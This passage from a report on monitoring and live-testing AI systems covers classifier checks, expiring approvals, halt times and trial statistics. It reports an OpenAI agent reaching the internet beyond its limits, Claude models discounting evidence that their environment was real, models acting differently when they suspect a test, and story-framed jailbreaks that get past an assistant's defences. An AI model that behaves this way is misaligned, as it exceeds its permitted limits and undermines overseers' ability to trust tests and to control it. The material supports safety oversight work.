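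A compromise is to hold each block of 30 words until the classifier has approved it. The first words then appear after 1.2 seconds and the last after 8.2 seconds, and the block with the dose never appears. For most chatbots this is better than either extreme, though it needs more computing. The classifier has to reread everything written so far each time it checks a block, because one block may name the medicine and the next give only a number. It therefore reads 1,080 words to check a 240-word answer in eight blocks.

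False alarms also add up, as with the DLR image checks. If each of the eight checks wrongly stops 0.5% of acceptable answers, the assistant could cut off up to 4% of them mid-sentence. Checking each block separately can also miss omissions. The assistant might list the refund rules correctly but leave out the exception that applies to this passenger. Every block would then pass, but the complete answer would be misleading. Where such an omission could do serious harm, the company should hold the whole answer until it has been checked.

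### Approvals that expire

Suppose the assistant submits a €40 refund to a second language model for approval. While that model is processing the request, a member of staff pays the same refund by hand. The approval arrives two seconds later and was correct for the records the model checked, but the company now pays the refund twice.

In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured how often approvals go out of date in this way. They used five simulated systems that adjust themselves while running, each with a numerical limit that determined whether an action was acceptable. A network of connected devices, for instance, had to lose no more than 10% of its data packets. They applied an exact rule to each proposed action twice, first under the conditions at the time of the check and then, with the action unchanged, under the conditions recorded K steps later.

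Their main measure, the *approval-expiry rate*, is

P(unacceptable at step t + K | passed, and acceptable at step t).

The analysis excludes approvals that were wrong from the start, so any failure it counts comes from the delay. The delay Δ starts at the observation the approval is based on, so it includes the time before the checker received anything. In control steps, the delay is K = ⌈Δ/T⌉, where T is the time between steps. If the checker's approval comes 2 seconds after the observation and the system acts every 0.25 seconds, K = 8.

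At eight steps, between 3% and 25% of correct approvals had expired:

| Simulated system | Expired approvals | With an expiry rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Network of connected devices** | 24.0% | 0% |
| **Cloud computing simulator** | 24.7% | 0% |
| **Self-repairing online marketplace** | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| **Object detection under changing load** | 6.8% | 0% |
| **Distribution of computing jobs** | 3.4% | 0.6% |

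Shraga and colleagues also counted every change of verdict, including changes from unacceptable to acceptable. In the marketplace, 16.5% of verdicts had changed after one step and 32.7% after eight. In the device network and the cloud simulator, nearly 48% had changed after one step, and the figure hardly rose after that. A faster checker that cut the delay from eight steps to one would therefore help much more in the marketplace than in the other two systems, where it would make little difference.

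The last column of the table shows the effect of the researchers' remedy, which gives each approval its own expiry time. The number of steps for which it stays valid is roughly

distance from the limit ÷ recent change per step.

If the network is losing 6% of its packets, 4 percentage points below the limit, and the loss rate has recently moved by 0.4 points a step, the approval is valid for 4 ÷ 0.4, or 10 steps. An approval that is eight steps old can still take effect. If the rate has been moving by 1 point a step, the approval is valid for only four steps, and the system uses its fallback instead. The rule needs no second call to the language model. But it relies on the near future resembling the recent past, so a sudden jump from 6% to 11% would break the limit while the approval still counted as valid.

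Rejecting everything would also give zeros, so Shraga and colleagues measured performance too, but only for the device network. Its average reward was −960 with the expiry rule, the same as with no time check, and −1,200 with a fixed deadline for every approval. For the other four systems, the zeros could partly reflect needless rejections.

In these trials the approvals came from the exact rule, not from a language model. The researchers tested four small language models as checkers separately, on the device network. Between 11.5% and 36.8% of the models' approvals were invalid by the time the action took effect, including any that were already wrong when given. Nobody has yet shown how well the expiry rule works with a checker whose approvals can be wrong from the start as well as become invalid later.

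The bus company can prevent the double refund more simply by having a program recheck the booking immediately before paying. The check takes a few milliseconds. The language model still decides whether the passenger deserves a refund, and the program confirms that nobody has paid it yet.

### When a check times out

A checker may be overloaded or unreachable, so the agent can't wait for it indefinitely. When the time runs out, the software either blocks the action, which engineers call *failing closed*, or lets it through unchecked, called *failing open*. Blocking costs less on average if

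q × H > (1 − q) × D,

where q is the probability that an action whose check timed out is out of bounds, H is the harm from such an action and D is the cost of blocking an acceptable one.

Suppose q is 0.5%. A wrongful refund costs the company €50, and a passenger who waits an hour for a proper refund loses perhaps €0.10. The expected loss is €0.25 from allowing the refund and about €0.10 from blocking it, so the company should block it. For a timetable search, an out-of-bounds request might do €1 of harm, while a passenger who can't find a bus loses €0.50. The expected loss is then half a cent from allowing the search and about 50 cents from blocking it, so the company should allow it.

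Averages are a poor guide when the harm is very large or irreversible. An agent should never delete the booking records without a verdict. Letting an action through is safer when a later check can still catch a mistake, as with a draft answer that the output classifier has not yet screened.

The value of q is also easy to underestimate. Long and complicated requests take longest to check, and they may be out of bounds more often than others. During an overload, all checks may time out at once, leaving a company that fails open with none. The clinical design by Malomgré and Simoens instead blocks or halts the action if either of its two uncertainties is too high, even when the safety score is good, and sends the case for audit. A check that returns no verdict leaves at least as much uncertainty, so a hospital should treat it the same way.

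Blocking an agent's action can cause harm because, as Shraga and colleagues point out, doing nothing is not inherently safe. Suppose an agent is allowed to replace a broken-down bus, and it has already cancelled the old bus when the check on the new one times out. If the software blocks the second step, passengers have no bus. The company should have the checker approve both steps together before the agent begins the first.

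An approval can also arrive after the time limit. If the check times out after 2 seconds and the approval comes after 3, the software has to discard it, or the agent could carry out an action that the fallback has already replaced.

### Stopping an agent within 35 seconds

Checks before each action will miss some problems, and then someone has to stop the agent altogether. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company can stop its research models' output on a job within 35 seconds of a halt order. An agent that acts every 2 seconds could take 17 more actions in that time.

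If the bus company could tolerate five unwanted actions, its response window would be 10 seconds, and a 35-second halt would be too slow even with instant detection. Teams of agents make this worse. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem. If each agent acted every 2 seconds, a team that size could take 170,000 actions before the halt took effect.

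OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system used for the halt. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, a monitor sends this system the identification number of the job to be stopped. When the job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because that software stores permissions briefly, and OpenAI is working to remove the delay. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all such requests.

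The halt blocks new model output, but a file transfer the agent has already started needs no further output, so testers would have to confirm separately that it stops. The 35-second figure applies only to research jobs. OpenAI's public services use a different, more centralised arrangement, and a company using them would have to measure its own halt time.

Most of the response time can pass before the order to pause. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the job if they can't. Pausing is a sensible default when staff can't rule out a breach in time, but the job can keep running until they decide. If both steps take the full 30 minutes,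 the agent can take 1,800 actions before the order and 17 after it. The monitors can also pause some jobs directly, which removes the 30 minutes for staff review.

On 20 September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training environments reached the internet, which was outside its limits. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the times. The last column assumes one action every 2 seconds, since the agent's real pace isn't public:

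| Event | Time since the agent's first successful outside query | Possible actions so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 12 min | 360 |
| **A staff member acknowledges the alert** | 15 min | 450 |
| **Staff end the run by hand** | About 2 h 42 min | About 4,860 |

OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. The monitor worked, and someone was looking at the alert within three minutes, but more than 90% of the total time came after that. If staff had ordered a halt when they acknowledged the alert, the run would have ended in less than 16 minutes, even if the halt had taken the full 35 seconds. A quick halt therefore helps only if the order promptly follows the alert.

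### Surroundings that the model misjudges

An agent learns about its surroundings largely from its instructions, which can be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models had instructions describing a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The models came across evidence that their surroundings were real and discounted it.

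A few days earlier, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had named motivated reasoning as one of two alignment problems behind incidents of this kind. Motivated reasoning means favouring a conclusion because it is convenient. If a task is acceptable only in a simulation, a model can carry on with it by concluding that its surroundings are simulated. The model is then more likely to mistake a real environment for a simulation in the cases where that mistake does most harm.

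The model's own assessment is therefore a poor monitor for this limit. The written task doesn't change when someone connects a test system to the real world, so the time limit has to run from the moment of connection, whether or not the model detects it. A simple program outside the model can do the checking. The bus company could give its trial system a list of invented bank accounts and block payments to any other account. That rule works even if the agent classifies all the passengers as imaginary.

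Developers can train models to act the same way in tests as in real use. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's written principles for Claude, which call it prudent "to behave as if the consequences may be real". Anthropic's measurements suggest that its models don't yet do this consistently. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, an automated judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The share was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.

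Cheema points out that the published figures don't show whether the model's belief that it was being tested made it more careful or less, or by how much. A company needs to know which, because if the model is more careful when it suspects a test, a trial will overstate how well it keeps to its limits in ordinary service. If it is less careful, the risk is that it will exceed its limits in real situations that resemble tests, such as when a passenger's booking is under the name "Test".

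## What to test before release and what to test live

The bus company can test its assistant in three ways before release. In a *benchmark evaluation*, testers run a fixed set of questions with known answers and count how many the assistant gets right. In an *adversarial evaluation*, they use a set procedure to alter the inputs in ways designed to cause errors, such as rewording each forbidden question in 50 ways, and count the correct responses again. In *red-teaming*, testers work without a fixed set of questions or procedure, trying something, seeing how the assistant reacts, and changing their approach until they find a failure or run out of time.

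All three can use a copy of the assistant on a test computer. A live test uses the service that passengers use, which changes what a pass means:

| | Benchmark evaluation | Adversarial evaluation | Red-teaming | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | How often is the answer right on this set? | How far does accuracy fall under this attack? | Can anyone make it fail, and how? | How often does the service respond in time to this kind of input? |
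| **Who picks the inputs** | The benchmark's authors | An attack procedure | People or programs looking for a failure | Testers, who sample from stated kinds |
| **What is running** | Usually the model alone | Usually the model, sometimes with its filters | The model or most of the product | The whole service, with its staff and network |
| **Timing** | Rarely more than computing time | Rarely | Rarely | From the crossing to the completed response |
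| **What a pass supports** | Accuracy on similar inputs | Resistance to that attack at that strength | These testers found nothing with the effort they spent | A rate of timely responses for those kinds of input |
| **Danger to bystanders** | Almost none | Almost none | Low if the test system is isolated | Depends on the response, from none to serious |

The table describes usual practice, with exceptions. Red-teamers can attack a service after its release, and a company can time a benchmark. Testing away from the public isn't always harmless. The misconfiguration that connected Claude models to the open internet happened during cybersecurity tests.

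### Searching and sampling

A red team's success rate doesn't estimate how often a system fails in use, because red-teamers concentrate on whatever seems most likely to work. Suppose people ask the assistant about doses in three ways, and it wrongly gives a dose at a different rate for each:

| Way of asking | Share of passengers' dose questions | Share of the red team's attempts | Assistant gives a dose |
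|---|---|---|---|
| **Directly** | 94% | 10% | 0.5% |
| **Over several messages** | 5.9% | 20% | 10% |
| **Inside a made-up story** | 0.1% | 70% | 80% |

Multiplying each share by its failure rate and adding the results gives the overall failure rate. For the same assistant, this is 0.47% + 0.59% + 0.08%, or 1.1%, for passengers and 58% for the red team. A second red team testing that assistant would report 7% if it never thought of the story and spent a third of its attempts on direct questions and the rest on longer conversations.

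The company can't reliably convert the red team's results into a rate for passengers. To do that, it would need to know how often passengers ask in each way, and the red team would need to have used typical examples of each. Red-teamers' examples aren't typical, because they normally keep a wording that almost worked and improve it. But the red team did discover that stories get past the assistant's defences, so the company can fix that weakness and add stories to the kinds of input it tests later.

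Live testers instead draw their questions at random from a collection that resembles what passengers ask. The share of failures estimates the failure rate for such questions, but it is a poor guide to whether a person who wants a dose and keeps trying will eventually get one. Even if each attempt had only a 1.1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, someone who made 100 would have about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who learned from each refusal would probably need far fewer attempts.

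This matters less for the bus in fog, because fog doesn't adapt to a better detector. A rate measured in one winter remains useful in the next, as long as the fog and the bus are similar. If someone shines a laser at the cameras, the company faces an adversary again and needs a red team.

### Passing one test and failing the other

A red team spends two weeks testing a copy of the assistant and never gets it to give a dose, because the input classifier stops every attempt. On the first Friday of the school holidays, the classifier in the live service receives ten times as many messages as the copy did. It times out, and the company has set the software to let messages through when it does. A passenger asks directly how many tablets to give a six-year-old, and the assistant answers. A live test at a busy hour could have found this fault with the simplest question on the list, but a test on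 a quiet Tuesday would have missed it.

Live testing can also miss a failure that a red-teamer finds. For example, live testers might send 400 ordinary questions about doses over a month that includes the busiest hours, and the assistant might decline every one within 2 seconds. A red-teamer might then get a dose in ten minutes by asking for a story in which a nurse reads the leaflet aloud. The live testers' result would be correct for the questions they sampled, but those didn't include requests for stories.

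The San Francisco power cut resembles the first case, because the delays came from the queue for remote help and not from any one car's software.

### What NIST found about monitoring

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report on how organisations measure AI systems after release. The team reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, which drew about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way.

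The result is six categories of monitoring:

- *Functionality* covers whether the system still works as intended.
- *Operational* monitoring covers whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service.
- *Human factors* covers how people interact with the system, including its transparency and the quality of its output.
- *Security* covers attacks and misuse.
- *Compliance* covers laws, standards and guidelines.
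- *Large-scale impacts* covers wide effects on people's well-being.

A slow response to an out-of-bounds input can have causes in several categories at once. If the bus responds late to fog, the detector may have been slow (functionality), the data link may have been overloaded (operational), or a remote operator may have misread the alert (human factors). If a company has a separate team for each category, every team could meet its own target without anyone measuring the total response time.

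Several of the gaps that Rao and colleagues list affect detection. Participants wanted agreed baselines for normal performance and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction. They had no reliable way to tell when a model had become outdated. They also lacked trustworthy correct answers to compare with a live system's output. The literature describes such answers as late, expensive or missing.

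Other gaps affect the response. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". According to one of the reviewed papers, human overseers may not keep up with the speed and complexity of a live system. Logs are also a serious problem for a timed test, because the parts of a large system often record events separately and messages between them take time. If the clock in the control room is 2 seconds behind the clock on the bus, an alarm that reaches the control room 1.2 seconds after the fog will seem to have arrived 0.8 seconds before it.

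These findings are mostly opinions from people who work in the field, and the report doesn't measure how common each gap is. It also concentrates on generative AI, so it is weaker evidence about vehicles. It does give good reasons for not relying on pre-release tests: they mostly take place in controlled settings, the same input can produce different outputs, and some models can detect that they are being evaluated. But these are reasons to measure deployed systems in general. Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any measurement after deployment, which includes both live tests and watching the logs, and they don't compare the two.

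### What the rules require in service

Under UN Regulation No. 185, manufacturers must continuously monitor and report on their vehicles' performance, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data, according to UN News. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party, expects the regulation to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The parallel Global Technical Regulation has existed since 24 June 2026 but is not directly binding. NHTSA explained in January that each country must start its own process for writing such a regulation into national rules, but can decline to adopt it if it gives its reasons.

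The January draft of the parallel regulation required manufacturers to report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, objected to the draft's thresholds. One was an injury that needs medical attention, which the group said could include getting a bandage from a pharmacy. Another was damage that requires a tow truck, but a minor collision can disable a sensor and leave an automated car unable to drive.

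Thresholds based on harm would miss most late responses to out-of-bounds conditions. If a bus takes 30 seconds to detect fog on an empty road, no one is likely to need medical care and no vehicle is likely to need towing. The draft guidance for the two regulations also has an entry for operation outside the operational design domain, which a proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would describe as a failure to meet the domain's conditions. This entry is closer to what a timed test measures. But if the vehicle doesn't detect the fog, the manufacturer can't report the failure unless it learns of the fog from another source.

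Some of the details that matter most for timing are still undecided. In October 2026 the United Kingdom set out three options for what one class of vehicle should record after it leaves its domain, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If recording stopped at the boundary, the record would end just as the response window began. The United Kingdom also suggested possible new requirements for what a vehicle does when expected remote support doesn't arrive. The European Commission's suggested amendments include an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

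The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) already covers part of this. It provides for manufacturers to report specified data from vehicles in use to the authorities that approve the vehicles.

Articles 15 and 72 of the EU's AI Act set more general duties for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, but neither sets a response time. Article 15 requires these systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as a way to achieve this resilience. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use.

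Neither of the bus company's systems would normally fall under these two articles. Vehicles that need type approval are largely outside the Act, although future vehicle rules have to take Article 15 into account. An assistant that answers questions about timetables isn't high-risk. A system that lowers the speed limit on a motorway in fog probably would be, because the Act's high-risk list includes safety components used in managing road traffic.

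The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 for the uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has entered into force, according to a headline in ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Commission's November 2025 proposal for that law would have postponed the duties until no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. It would also have postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and Article 72 has little practical effect until those rules apply. Parliament and the Council can change the proposed dates, so a provider should take its deadline from the amended Act.

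Articles 15 and 72 don't require a live test with injected inputs. For the UN rules, GlobalAutoRegs describes validation by simulation, track tests and real-world tests, followed by monitoring and reporting, with no duty to inject out-of-bounds inputs into vehicles in service. Authorities may also run confirmatory tests. The trading rules come closer to requiring a live test, since firms must periodically test how quickly they can reach the right staff. A manufacturer could still include live test results in its safety case to show that its vehicles meet the response window it proposes.

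### Objections to live testing

The objection that live tests endanger the public is strong when the system controls a vehicle. A bus that stops on the hard shoulder in response to artificial fog can still cause a crash. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says that real-world confirmatory tests raise questions about safety during the test, liability, and how much testing is enough. It suggests that authorities could audit the manufacturer's own tests instead.

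The danger of testing has to be weighed against the danger of not knowing how often responses are late. Together, the company's buses encounter fog 10,000 times a year. If 5% of responses are late and the company expects 1%, there will be 400 more late responses a year than expected, with passengers on board and nobody ready to intervene. Sixty planned trials on empty buses, each with a trained driver at the controls, could reveal the difference at much lower risk. An audit can check whether the manufacturer tested properly, but it can't find a delay that the manufacturer never measured.

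That argument doesn't justify every live test. Nobody should send a bus into deep floodwater on a public road to find out whether it stops. The objection to live testing is much weaker for the assistant, because the testers write the messages themselves and no passenger sees the replies. But a test that ends with a request to staff takes up their time, so the company should be able to cancel it if real passengers are waiting.

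Simulation can't replace live tests, because a simulator includes only the delays that its engineers know about. Suppose a simulated bus starts braking 1.5 seconds after crossing into fog and stops after 142 metres. On the real bus, the computer also uploads video to the depot, which slows the detector by 0.4 seconds. The bus then needs 152 metres to stop and hits a lorry just beyond the 150 metres its cameras could see. More simulated runs would not reveal this problem, because the simulator doesn't include the upload. Simulation is still clearly the better tool for testing variety and dangerous conditions, since it can run a million fog banks overnight, including ones with a lorry in every position, without hurting anyone.

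A modest number of live trials can show whether the simulator's times are realistic. If the live and simulated times agree, the company has good reason to trust the simulator for similar cases that it can't try on the road. If they differ, the engineers know that the simulator is missing something. The UN rules require manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the draft extended this requirement to the qualifications of individual staff. A comparison with live times seems better evidence than a list of qualifications, at least for delays.

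The hardest objection to answer is that passive monitoring already provides the evidence. A company that records every alarm and response observes real conditions as often as they actually occur, without adding danger. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 publications and describes monitoring as an extension of testing, needed because no test before release can cover every situation. The review identifies monitoring's main weakness as well: the correct answers are often unavailable while a system is running, so engineers use changes in its inputs and predictions as a substitute for its performance.

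To measure how often a live system responds within the set time, testers need to know every time it crossed its bounds, and the system's own logs don't reliably record this. Suppose the buses' logs for one winter contain 900 fog alarms, and the bus completed its response in time after 891 of them. The company could report a success rate of 99%. But roadside weather stations show that the buses met fog 1,200 times and that no alarm sounded 300 of those times, so the true rate is 891 out of 1,200, or 74%.

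With enough weather stations, passive monitoring could find this without any injected inputs. Companies should use such independent records wherever they exist. But many conditions have no such records, and rare conditions may not occur for years. For example, nobody keeps a separate record of every message that asks for medical advice, so the assistant's misses are much harder to count unless testers send some of those messages themselves.

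Near misses can partly substitute for crashes because they are more common. The European Commission tested several near-miss indicators on driving records that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 88.3%, and time to collision did so with an AUROC of 83.2%. Both indicators require another vehicle or object nearby, so neither would detect a bus's late response to fog on an empty road.

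Passive monitoring measures how often the system encounters each condition, which a live test can't do. The company needs that frequency to convert a failure rate from live tests into an expected number of late or missed responses a year.

### Choosing a test for a question

The choice depends on what has to be running for the answer to be right, and on whether the company wants to know if a failure is possible or how often it happens:

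| | Can it fail? | How often does it fail? |
|---|---|---|
| **The model or software determines the answer** | Adversarial evaluation or red-teaming before release | Benchmark evaluation on inputs like those in use |
| **Staff, network or workload can change the answer** | Red-teaming of the complete service, in rehearsal or after release | Live test |

Red-teamers can test whether a clever wording gets a dose out of the assistant. A benchmark can measure how often the fog detector misses fog at 140 metres of visibility, if the pictures come from the bus's own cameras. Measuring how often a remote operator answers within 90 seconds on a Friday evening requires a live test, because the operators, their workload and the network all affect the result.

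If a live test of the whole response would be too dangerous, the company should test its parts separately. For floodwater, it can test on a closed track whether the bus stops, and test live how long a flood alert takes to reach the control room and how long the staff take to answer it. It then has to add the times and state that nobody has tested the whole response at once.

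## Designing, running and scoring the live test

Testers must make most of their decisions before the first trial. They choose the inputs, decide how to inject them, limit the harm the trials could do, synchronise the clocks and agree whom to tell. They also set the number of trials and the pass mark in advance, because after seeing the results they could easily pick a pass mark the system has already met. Airports have tested their baggage screeners this way for at least twenty years, and researchers have measured how well it works.

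### Threat image projection

Guns and bombs are so rare in hand luggage that an airport can't learn from routine screening how well a screener would spot one. *Threat image projection* tests screeners during their normal work by occasionally adding a prerecorded image of a weapon at a random position in the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports the weapon, the software immediately reveals that it was fictional, and the screener checks the bag again without it so that the bag still gets a proper inspection. The screener's score is the *hit rate*, the share of fictional items reported.

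Airports add fictional items to the images of between 1% and 4% of bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed four years of records from a European airport, covering 1.2 million fictional items and 728 screeners, and compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of the real items. Those whose hit rate on fictional items was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding a real one, which would take a screener from 79% to about 85%.

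Telling strong screeners from weak ones with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences, took about 100 projections per screener. The number needed rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last, probably because many screeners were by then scoring close to the maximum. They may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its image library each year, so some images could stay in use for a long time.

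Some of the images also look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners judged that 34% of a sample had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) measured the effect by having 83 screeners search for the items in 600 such images. Items that lay at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to find. Without that flaw, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

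Easy bags distorted the score far more. Leaving out bags with little in them lowered the detection rate by about 10 percentage points, and a smuggler would presumably choose a full bag. The researchers recommend projecting more of the items into bags of at least medium complexity, where only 6% of images had flaws, compared with 24% overall.

Threat image projection tests only one person's decision, whereas a covert test can also show whether a colleague then searches the right bag. Projecting items into images of real bags yields only hits and misses. Some systems instead show complete images of prepared bags, including harmless ones, so they can measure false alarms too. This works only where screeners can't see the real bag next to the machine.

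### Choosing and injecting the inputs

Testers inject inputs because many failures are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains for teams of software agents. They need to test each kind of input at more than one severity. For the driverless bus, whose minimum visibility is 150 metres, they might choose 140 metres, where fog is hardest to detect, and 50 metres, where a miss is most dangerous. Trials at 160 metres, where the bus should carry on, would reveal false alarms close to the limit.

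Netflix does something similar when it deliberately disrupts parts of its video service while customers are watching. Engineers call this *chaos engineering*. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes the company's software, which delays a component's replies until just before other components would stop waiting for them. A separate experiment delays the replies slightly longer, so the fallback has to take over.

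There are four main ways to inject an input, and each leaves out a different part of the system:

| Method | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **Physical staging** | A fog machine on a closed road, or the mannequins in the DLR flights | Differences between staged and natural conditions |
| **Altered sensor data** | Artificial fog in the camera feed | The camera, including its delay |
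| **Marked request** | A tester's message with a hidden label that stops any refund | Whatever the label switches off |
| **Shadow copy** | A second copy of the assistant that receives real messages but whose replies go nowhere | The fallback's effects, and the staff |

The bus company could combine two of these. Testers could measure the camera's delay in twenty trials with a fog machine, then add the longest delay they saw to the times from several hundred trials with altered images.

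Testers who mark requests with a label have to decide which components can read it. Netflix labels every request from the chosen customers, and the label travels with the request so that each component can identify which call should fail. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a tool that adds a header to the false responses it sends to an agent. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) marks the fault in the log of the agents' actions. For the bus company's assistant, the refund software has to read the label, but the language model and its classifiers must not, because they could then treat test messages differently.

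A shadow copy avoids that problem because its inputs are real. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. To predict how often a new model would misbehave after release, they had it write the next reply in real conversations. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but one form of cheating that they expected in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies occurred in 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test and release environments, such as the tools the model could use. Response times depend even more directly on the environment, so a company should check some of the copy's times against the real service before relying on them.

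### Limiting the harm

Netflix normally runs an experiment on 1% of its customers and compares them with another 1% whose service it does not change. All experiments together may affect at most 5% of the traffic in a region. Experiments run only on weekdays from 9 to 5, when engineers are at work to deal with problems, and never while the company is moving traffic away from a region in trouble.

The software also stops an experiment automatically if it is harming customers too much. Netflix's usual monitoring data was about five minutes old, too old for this purpose, so the engineers added a separate count of successful and failed video starts that updates every second. They had to raise the error threshold substantially because a single device that kept failing could stop an experiment. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of the method, reports advice to start small and to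 test on the live system only if engineers can control the fault, and otherwise to use an isolated copy.

The bus company tests empty buses with a trained driver aboard, so it also needs a written rule for scoring trials that the driver cuts short. If the driver brakes because the bus hasn't responded to the fog, the trial is a failure. If the driver brakes for a deer half a second after the fog begins, the trial doesn't show whether the bus would have responded in time, and the testers should repeat it. Without such a rule, they might discard the most alarming trials as "interrupted".

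### Setting the clocks and telling the staff

By the recorded times, the bus in the fog bank met its 10-second window with 0.2 seconds to spare. But if the clock that recorded the standstill was 0.3 seconds behind the clock that recorded the fog, the bus took 10.1 seconds and failed. Testers should measure the difference between clocks before and after each session, correct for it, and add the remaining uncertainty to every response time. It is simpler to time the whole response on one device and use the other clocks only to measure how long each stage took.

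The start of the timing can be uncertain too. If a roadside meter measures visibility once a second, visibility may have dropped below the 150-metre limit almost a second before the first reading that shows it. The cautious choice is to start timing at the last reading above the limit. This can make a response look up to a second slower than it was, so testing a bus with 0.2 seconds to spare requires a meter that takes readings more often.

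Baggage screeners know that the airport tests them but not which bags contain a fictional item. The same approach suits the bus company's remote operators, who should know that trials happen but not when. Somebody on each shift must know the schedule and be able to cancel a trial. If a trial could lead someone to call the police or an ambulance, those services also need to know beforehand.

### How many trials

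A response fails if it is late, missing or wrong. If 1% of a system's responses fail, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. The probability is even lower for a system that fails more often. Testers who see no failures in 299 trials can therefore state with 95% confidence that at least 99% of the system's responses are correct and on time.

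One unlucky trial would sink that test, so testers may prefer to allow k failures. They then need the smallest n for which

Σ C(n, i) × 0.01ⁱ × 0.99ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. The last column gives the chance that a good system passes, one that fails only once in 500 responses:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that the good system passes |
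|---|---|---|
| **0** | 299 | 55% |
| **1** | 473 | 76% |
| **2** | 628 | 87% |

All three tests give the same protection against a bad system, but the shortest rejects the good one almost half the time. A test that allows no failures compares the slowest of 299 responses with the window, and that response usually takes longer than the 99th percentile that the claim is about. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) list the same sample sizes for computer simulations in nuclear safety in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*. For data that follow a bell curve, they found that the highest of 299 values overestimates the 99th percentile by 24%, and the third-highest of 628 by 14%. The sample sizes don't depend on a bell curve, which is useful because response times rarely follow one.

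Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan 299 trials but extend to 473 after one failure and to 628 after two, a system that fails 1% of the time has about a 9% chance of passing, instead of 5%.

A small test can support only a limited claim. Even if all sixty planned trials on empty buses succeeded, the company could claim only that at least 95% of responses are in time. That claim requires 59 trials without a failure.

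### What independence requires

These calculations assume that every trial has the same chance of failing and that one result gives no information about the next. If testers sent the assistant 473 copies of the same question within a minute, they would learn little more than they would from one, because the same classifier would process every copy under the same workload. Testers should vary whatever could affect the result, such as the wording, the time of day, the vehicle and the staff on duty.

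Trials run in groups provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Suppose testers run 43 sessions of 11 trials, or 473 trials, and ρ is 0.1. The divisor is 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2, so the trials are equivalent to about 236 independent ones, too few to support the 99% claim even if there are no failures. Buser and colleagues had the same problem because most screeners in their covert tests appeared more than once, and they used a statistical model that groups the results by screener.

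The system also has to stay the same throughout the test. If the company updates the assistant on the tenth day, the trials before and after the update belong to two different tests.

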